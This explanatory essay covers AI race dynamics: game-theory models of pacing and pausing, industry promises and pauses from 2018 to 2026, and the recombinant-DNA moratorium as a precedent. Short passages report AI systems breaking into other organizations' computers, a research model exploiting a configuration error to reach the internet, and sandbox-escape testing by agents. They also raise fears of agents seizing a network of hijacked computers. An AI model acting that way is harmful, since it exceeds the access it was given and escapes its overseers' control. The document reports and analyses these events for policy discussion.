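Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance. They expected players to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and expected players' attitudes to risk to influence how often they chose it. But players were unsafe about equally often at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict what they did in the race.

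The design may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table, calculated from the rules, shows a player's expected points after nine rounds against an opponent who always played safe.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe move was enough to win, and it was nearly as good a choice at 90 percent as at 10. The comparison is simplified, since real opponents could see the move and respond, but it suggests that a large penalty for constant carelessness does little to deter a player who needs to be only slightly faster than a careful rival.

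The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that group seem to have acted unsafely somewhat more often than the others. The signs of the test statistics and regression coefficients suggest this, although one of the paper's captions reports the opposite. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for earlier events in the race.

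After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. An unsafe move by the opponent raised a 50 percent chance of choosing it to about 65 percent. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

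The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just been safe, being one step behind raised the same 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only in a version of the analysis that included each player's first move. But among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of the opponent's last move and of position in the race both fell just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level.

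The finding about opponents is therefore plausible but needs a new experiment designed to test it. It may not reflect cause and effect, because paired players share a history and may drift towards carelessness together. The game was also short, and each player's risk fell only on that player. A catastrophe caused by one AI laboratory could hurt its competitors too, which gives all of them a reason for restraint that the players did not have.

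### When the danger itself slows companies down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from this shared danger. They describe two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Knowledge about safety advances by itself at a speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, there is a hazard rate λ of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A racing company's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and a racing rival shrinks them at a smaller rate β.

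The simplest case is a hazard that stays the same however far the leading company has gone beyond the safe level. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β). Pacing together is better for both if the hazard is higher than that:

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

A company whose rival races regardless has a harder choice. Slowing down costs it (1 − g) × α in growth, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. If it is in the lead, it also avoids danger only until the rival catches up. Slowing down still pays if

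λ > (1 − g) × α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both race, or both pace themselves |
| Above 1 | Both pace themselves |

In the middle range, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the hazard is 0.75 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3. For every dollar of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and racing forever is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.36. Each company is therefore about 9 percent worse off when both race than when both pace, but neither can avoid that loss by changing only its own choice.

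Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a company gives up less by keeping to the pace of that research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But making AI less dangerous without speeding up safety knowledge can make disaster more likely. If the hazard drops from 1.1 to 0.4, companies that would have held back now race, and the chance of disaster within one unit of time rises from zero to 33 percent. The laboratories in Gan's model also sped up when they had to spend more on safety.

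Companies may also keep racing if their AI is already far beyond what anyone knows how to make safe. Waiting for safety to catch up would then mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so they may accept a level of risk that would have held them back at the start.

### Hidden progress

To hold back, companies have to know what their rivals are doing. A laboratory can keep a new model secret for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Fudenberg and Koh include such a delay in their analysis. During the delay, one company can race in secret while its rival still holds back. The rival races too once it finds out, but by then the first company has a lead it can keep.

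With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 0.75, cheating is worth

0.444 − 0.081 × e^(−2.25 × L)

for every dollar of current profit. Cheating is worth only 0.36 if the rival notices immediately, and approaches 0.44 as the delay grows. Since honest pacing is worth 0.40, cheating starts to pay when L is longer than about 0.27 units of time. That would be about three months if one unit is a year, or 16 months if it is five years. The calculation therefore doesn't give a deadline for real laboratories, but it explains why an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could help. By shortening the delay, the evaluator makes it safer for each company to hold back.

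This seems to contradict Armstrong and his coauthors, who found that more information usually increased the danger. But Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies see what their rivals do and can respond, so each knows that cheating will have consequences. Publishing a ranking of laboratories by capability could thus make them more reckless, while letting them verify that a rival has slowed down could make them more careful.

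### Stopping for good

Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would make it hard for two such companies to stop. In their model, a company that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing more powerful systems, so it ends once both companies have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

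If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, both will stop no later than the point where developing further would not be worth the danger even if the rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too. The same reasoning applies to more than two companies, as long as all of them see every decision.

News may take time to arrive, however. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard λ is 1, the discount rate r is 0.1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. For every dollar of current profit, the choices are worth:

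- 10 dollars if both companies stop now
- 1.18 dollars if both race until disaster
- 0.74 dollars if one stops and the other never finds out

A company that stops first hopes that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. Racing forever can be a stable outcome only if the rate ω at which the news arrives is at or below

ω = r × α / (λ − α + β) = 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 1/15

which means an average delay of 15 units of time or more. That is a surprisingly long delay, since a disaster arrives after one unit on average if they keep racing. At this threshold the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing in time. The gamble is still worth taking because survival is worth so much more than racing.

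Even with slower news, the companies may stop early if each expects the other to. With faster news they always stop eventually, but each would like to stop second, because it can earn a little more after its rival has stopped. So they may go past the point where they would stop with perfect information. If news arrives fast enough, the expected overshoot is small, because waiting gains them little.

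### Trusting a rival to stop

Companies may also worry that a rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh model each company as either rational, with the payoffs above, or "crazy", meaning it races forever. Neither company knows the other's type.

If news takes two units of time on average, the example gives these results:

| Chance that a rival is rational | What rational companies do |
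|---|---|
| Below 9% | Never stop |
| 9% to 17% | Stop at once or never, depending on what they expect |
| Above 17% | May stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

At even odds, two rational companies race forever at most 4.4 percent of the time. These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous that almost any chance of a joint stop is worth taking. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, a company will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

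When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can be harmful. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the companies can still agree to stop together on a certain date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting is safe enough to be tempting, so both wait and neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow is worthwhile only if news takes less than 0.56 units.

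A half-effective monitoring system could therefore be worse than none for companies that hardly trust each other. This result holds only for a narrow range of invented numbers, and nobody knows whether any real laboratories are in that range. Still, it is a reason for companies to agree in advance on what each will do once it has verified that the others have stopped.

### Where real laboratories differ

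Fudenberg and Koh's two models explain how self-interested companies could restrain themselves without a government. To use them for a forecast, one would have to know how well they fit the companies concerned, and several of their assumptions are doubtful:

- *Everyone agrees on the danger.* Real researchers' estimates differ enormously. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1, a company that believes the hazard is 0.8 would like to pace itself, but it can't do so safely next to one that believes it is 0.4.
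- *There are two identical companies.* In practice there are more, with different resources and in different countries. A newcomer could take advantage of a pause between the leaders.
- *Safety knowledge advances by itself.* A pause in capabilities does not slow it down in the model. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, believed that safety researchers needed access to the largest models. If so, a pause would buy less safety than the model implies.
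- *Companies want only profit and act as one person.* Executives may care about prestige, or about the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that counted the wider harm of a disaster would find it easier to hold back.
- *Disaster ends everyone's profits.* Smaller accidents, or ones that mainly hurt outsiders, would give companies less reason for restraint.

*Racing to Ruin* also depends on the danger ending when development does. That fits an AI system that might escape human control during training better than one that criminals could misuse years after its release. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a version in which existing systems stay dangerous. Companies then stop only if the hazard is growing at a rate of at least

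α × (r + λ)

With the numbers from their example, this is 0.5 × (0.1 + 1) = 0.55. If the hazard were 2 instead of 1, the companies would stop only once it was growing at a rate of 1.05. A high but steady hazard doesn't stop the race, because the companies face it whether or not they stop. A higher starting hazard makes them less willing to stop, since they have less of a future to protect.

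## Attempts to restrain the race from 2018 to 2026

People at the leading laboratories worried about a race from early on, and several made promises or proposals to prevent one. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests that competitors can rely on such a promise only if they know what would trigger it and can find out in time whether the company is keeping it. Few of the promises made before 2026 met both conditions.

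### Promises from before GPT-3

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would judge the odds, the competitor's values and its attention to safety, so no outsider could show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

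OpenAI has never announced that a competitor had met the condition. It came closest to joining one in November 2023, just after its board fired Altman. Reuters reported that the directors approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic, and that he declined. Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 restrained publication but not research. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, versions with 355 and 774 million in May and August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and let outside researchers study the risks, but it did not say what finding would make it stop. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the next smaller version. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By the final release,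 it had little left to withhold, because two recent graduates had published their own model of the full size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report led by OpenAI researchers, proposed ways to check AI developers' claims. It had 59 authors, according to GovAI, an AI governance research group then based at Oxford. The report recommended outside audits, teams that attack their own company's systems, rewards for people who find flaws, and a shared record of incidents. It also recommended that laboratories measure precisely how much computing power a project uses, which would help an inspector notice a training run larger than the company had admitted. These recommendations were voluntary. Laboratories did adopt outside testing, but OpenAI later kept the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 secret.

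Coordination between governments had come up even earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, summarized a 2018 strategy meeting of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit. It recommended that countries start by cooperating on concrete, low-stakes problems to create habits and institutions for harder ones. It also recommended a community of experts and decision-makers who trusted each other and could act quickly. The participant list included people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, but nobody from a government or an institution in mainland China. The paper acknowledged its authors' generally Western background as a limitation.

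### Sharing the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause to weaken the motive for racing. Under it, AI developers would promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits from AI. They would sign before anyone knew who would win, and a company that never earned such profits would owe nothing.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to Armstrong's model, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the companies' enmity. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let w be how bad the companies consider the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

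(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × w)

If the winner keeps the whole prize, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the winner has to give away half the prize and w is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72, which reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 28 percent. Both companies gain because the higher chance of surviving to enjoy the prize more than makes up for its smaller size. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the other company's from 0.20 to 0.47. If the winner gave away about 65 percent, the leader could choose total safety.

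Getting companies to sign is harder, since those that stay out also benefit from a safer race. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has joined. They find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning how strong the others are. After the race, however, the winner would still do better to keep the money and might be powerful enough to disrupt a lawsuit.

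No leading laboratory is known to have signed a windfall clause, though GovAI credits the idea with inspiring an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns resembled such a clause, but the cap no longer applies to Microsoft.

### From the 2023 letter to a weaker pledge

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022. The company says it held the model back, partly to do more safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

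On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, who registered a new AI company the same month he signed. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories did not pause, governments did not intervene to make them, and nobody had a tested way to verify a pause.

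GPT-4 then kept the top score on Epoch AI's index for almost a year, so the record of public models might look much the same if the laboratories had obeyed. In fact, they spent those months training their next models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but laws, auditors and ways of measuring computing power also take time to develop, and people could have begun that work on weaker models.

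In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to pause if a model gained such an ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had such an ability, and released the model on schedule.

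Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows the logic of Armstrong's model, in which a leader with a close rival gives up most of its safety. It also made the promise weakest in a close race, when it would be needed most. In Anthropic's defense, a laboratory that stops alone in Gan's model reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

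### The summer and autumn of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Most cases came from security tests that went wrong.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that the pause covered one kind of training and lasted two weeks, and that it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

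Employees of AI laboratories began to ask others to stop them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh say the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. This was a more modest request than the one in 2023, since the tools would have to be developed before any slowdown.

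Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those that had attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors have in some countries.
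- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Because laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

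The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did not all mean the same thing by it. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases, but the developer could still use the new model to build the next one.

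On 20 September, eight days after the essay, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the end of September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the training pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before the pause ended. Both companies must have trained these models earlier, so the releases aren't evidence that either sped up to take advantage of the pause.

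OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, a competitor holding back because it believed OpenAI had stopped would have been mistaken. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that evaluates AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

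### What the governments agreed to

President Trump rejected slowing down. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Gan expects it to leave the pace of the race unchanged because it sets no limit on speed.

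A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on the subject. This resembles the 2018 meeting's advice to begin with low stakes, though there is no sign that the white paper influenced it. Such a channel can keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but neither side promised to slow development. Chinese state media were suspicious of Amodei's proposal. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which saw it as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. When Amodei reviewed events at the end of November, he praised the incident channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but reported no agreement on pace.

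### Anthropic's delay and the proposed speed limits

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay would last until at least January and that no security incident prompted it. It is the clearest case so far of a leading laboratory slowing down as a precaution.

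Training had been due to start in November, so the delay is at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

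Anthropic's embedded evaluators are in the best position to check this, and they had begun work by then. But the blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see the most sensitive research can confirm that a large training run hasn't started, but may miss progress made by other means.

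Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Amodei would like a law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and that he compared the method to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

The comparison makes sense because research goes on during the wait with the previous model. If the new model speeds up research by a factor of s, a wait of d days costs

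d × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress at the faster speed. If each new model makes research 10 percent faster, the 14-day wait costs little more than a day, and a 90-day wait costs about eight. If each new model doubles the speed, they cost 7 and 45 days. The brake is therefore weak under ordinary conditions and becomes stronger as AI gets better at improving itself. A company that releases models in many small steps would feel it less, unless the waits add up.

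In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a federal law that included both kinds of limit, along with risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. To limit the overall pace, he considered capping the computing power that companies use to improve their models, but preferred to forbid companies from training or deploying a model beyond a certain level of ability without the right safeguards. A regulator would define the levels.

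Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day with an essay of their own. They proposed an adjustable cap on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, which a company could exceed only after proving its safeguards for the next level. To measure a model's intelligence, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which follows directly from the loss L in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^L

GPT-2's loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, meaning the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 gives about 5.6. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. The measure would also miss much of the progress since 2024, because reasoning models improved more by working through problems at length than by predicting text better. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not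 explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### How much time the pauses gained

The table compares the pauses with the recent pace of progress, using Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grows fivefold and the best score on its index rises by 14 points.

| Pause | Length | Growth in compute over that time | Rise in the top score over that time |
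|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 5% | 0.4 points |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 6% | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | at least 6 weeks | at least 20% | at least 1.6 points |
| Proposed in 2023 | at least 6 months | at least 124% | at least 7 points |

These figures are high estimates of the pauses' effect, because they assume that all progress at the laboratory stopped. Both of OpenAI's pauses were too short to detect in test scores. Anthropic's might be barely noticeable in the scores of its later models. Anthropic paused when Claude Fable 5.2 was six points above Epoch's trend line, so it was giving up about a quarter of that margin.

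The pauses had not reversed the general trend either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's call to slow down with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. That finding covers the months before the November delay, so it does not show that the delay failed.

### Will others press on?

The oldest objection to slowing down is that a competitor will take the lead. The record of American companies partly supports this. They quickly matched each other's promises when those required little sacrifice, as OpenAI did with evaluators, but OpenAI did not announce a delay of its own after Anthropic's.

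Amodei calls his answer to this objection a "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He offers no data, and the method works only for practices that recruits or customers care about. He also admits that while Anthropic has more influence when it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

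American officials object to a pause because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei partly agrees, and thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese laboratories train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have proved efficient and hear about promising ideas early. They would lose some of this help if American laboratories slowed down.

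The size of the effect depends on how the United States slows down. If its laboratories gave up half their computing power and it then grew fivefold a year as before, they would reach each level of compute later by

ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months. That would use up most of the lead if Chinese laboratories kept their speed. If they could only copy, the lead would stay the same. ChinaTalk expects something in between, with the United States losing a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. If American companies instead finished models as quickly as before and released them six months later, Chinese ones would have about six months less to learn from, and the true gap might even grow.

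All this depends on an estimate of what Chinese laboratories could do alone, which nobody has observed. They might invest more in original research if following others became less rewarding. Delaying a model's release also doesn't protect it from spies.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade Washington to slow down. She asked people there how far ahead the country needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Tests had shown Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, but people kept finding other reasons to think China was catching up. A policy of getting ahead first could therefore postpone pacing forever. One way to get further ahead is to let AI improve itself faster, which is what Amodei most wants to slow.

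### Would unused computing power cause a jump?

Chip factories keep producing during a pause in training, so a laboratory could use the accumulated chips afterwards for a much larger run than its last. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest possible run would be √5 ≈ 2.2 times as big after six months. The laboratory would skip the intermediate sizes at which researchers might have noticed a new danger. Altman made a related argument in February 2023, writing that building AGI sooner could make the transition more gradual because there would be less spare computing power. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars for new chip factories, which would have created more spare computing power.

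The jump after a pause would normally recover only part of the lost time. Larger runs also need researchers who know how to use them, and researchers learn this partly from the runs that a pause would prevent. A long pause would reduce revenue from new models, leaving less money for chips. A government could also lift a limit in stages so that training compute grew gradually.

The objection is strongest against a pause that covers only large training runs and ends on a fixed date, like the one proposed in 2023. Anthropic's delay has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the company's smaller experiments continue and will make the next large run more productive. But six weeks of growth adds only about 20 percent to the available compute, much less than the usual increase between model generations.

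### Who gains from the rules?

Critics also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would protect it. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise it. The revision concerned whether federal rules would override state laws. If a weak federal law replaced stricter state laws, the companies it was meant to restrain would benefit.

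In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Anthropic for a different reason. He agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower race. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. UA.News reports that its shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay. Other news also helped the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed slower development, but they evidently didn't think a six-week delay would cost the company much.

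In reply to the first charge, the economist Alex Tabarrok said that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view. AI is a prominent issue and most people are wary of the industry, so it has less influence over the rules. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that the new rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. How much this protects smaller companies depends on which companies the regulator counts as near the frontier.

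The companies' lobbying does not fully fit the theory either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted burdensome rules to keep out competitors would have had reason to support those audits. Self-interest also distorts the case against restraint. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales.

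Even companies that want to slow down face a legal obstacle. If competitors agree to develop products more slowly, a court may treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A limit set by law avoids this problem and also binds companies that would never have signed an agreement.

### The case for slowing down

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that it was possible to gain some time without everyone agreeing to slow down. A researcher could decline to work on the riskiest projects, a funder could fund other work, and a company or country could be more careful by itself. She complained that people who feared a catastrophe from AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea, because they tended to imagine a worldwide ban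 and conclude that it was impossible.

Grace also questioned whether racing is rational. In an ordinary arms race, the side with more weapons is safer. If an AI system is likely to kill everyone, whoever builds it first gains nothing, and even a selfish company would prefer not to build it.

That argument works only for people who think the danger is very high. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 5 percent may accept it for the sake of the prize. Belief in a higher risk doesn't always stop people either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and still defended the company as trying its best. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also keep racing, because their rivals would build AGI anyway.

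### A technology that scientists held back

Grace listed many valuable technologies that people had slowed or avoided, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. Recombinant DNA is the most instructive example for AI because scientists restrained themselves while competing.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other gave them genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health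 (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued its own version for the laboratories it funded and banned the riskiest experiments.

Several groups were then racing to make human insulin in bacteria. One at the University of California, San Francisco used a carrier for the DNA before the NIH had certified it, and had to repeat the work. A Harvard group flew to a high-security laboratory in England to do its experiment under the required conditions. Genentech, a start-up, won in 1978 with the method that needed the fewest precautions. It assembled the insulin genes from chemicals. Genes made this way fell under looser rules than genes from human cells. The rules pushed the competitors towards safer methods without stopping the race. The NIH relaxed its requirements after years of experiments had produced none of the feared accidents.

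The case shows that competitors can accept limits, but restraint was easier there than it is in AI. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered only a few experiments, while most of the field carried on. Biologists could tell from an experiment's description whether the ban covered it, whereas it is harder to tell in advance which abilities a larger AI model will have. The NIH could also withdraw money from a university that broke its rules. AI companies fund their research with revenue and investors' money, so the US government would need a law to impose similar conditions on them. The government already decides who may buy advanced chips abroad, but it has not restricted chip supplies to limit training at home.
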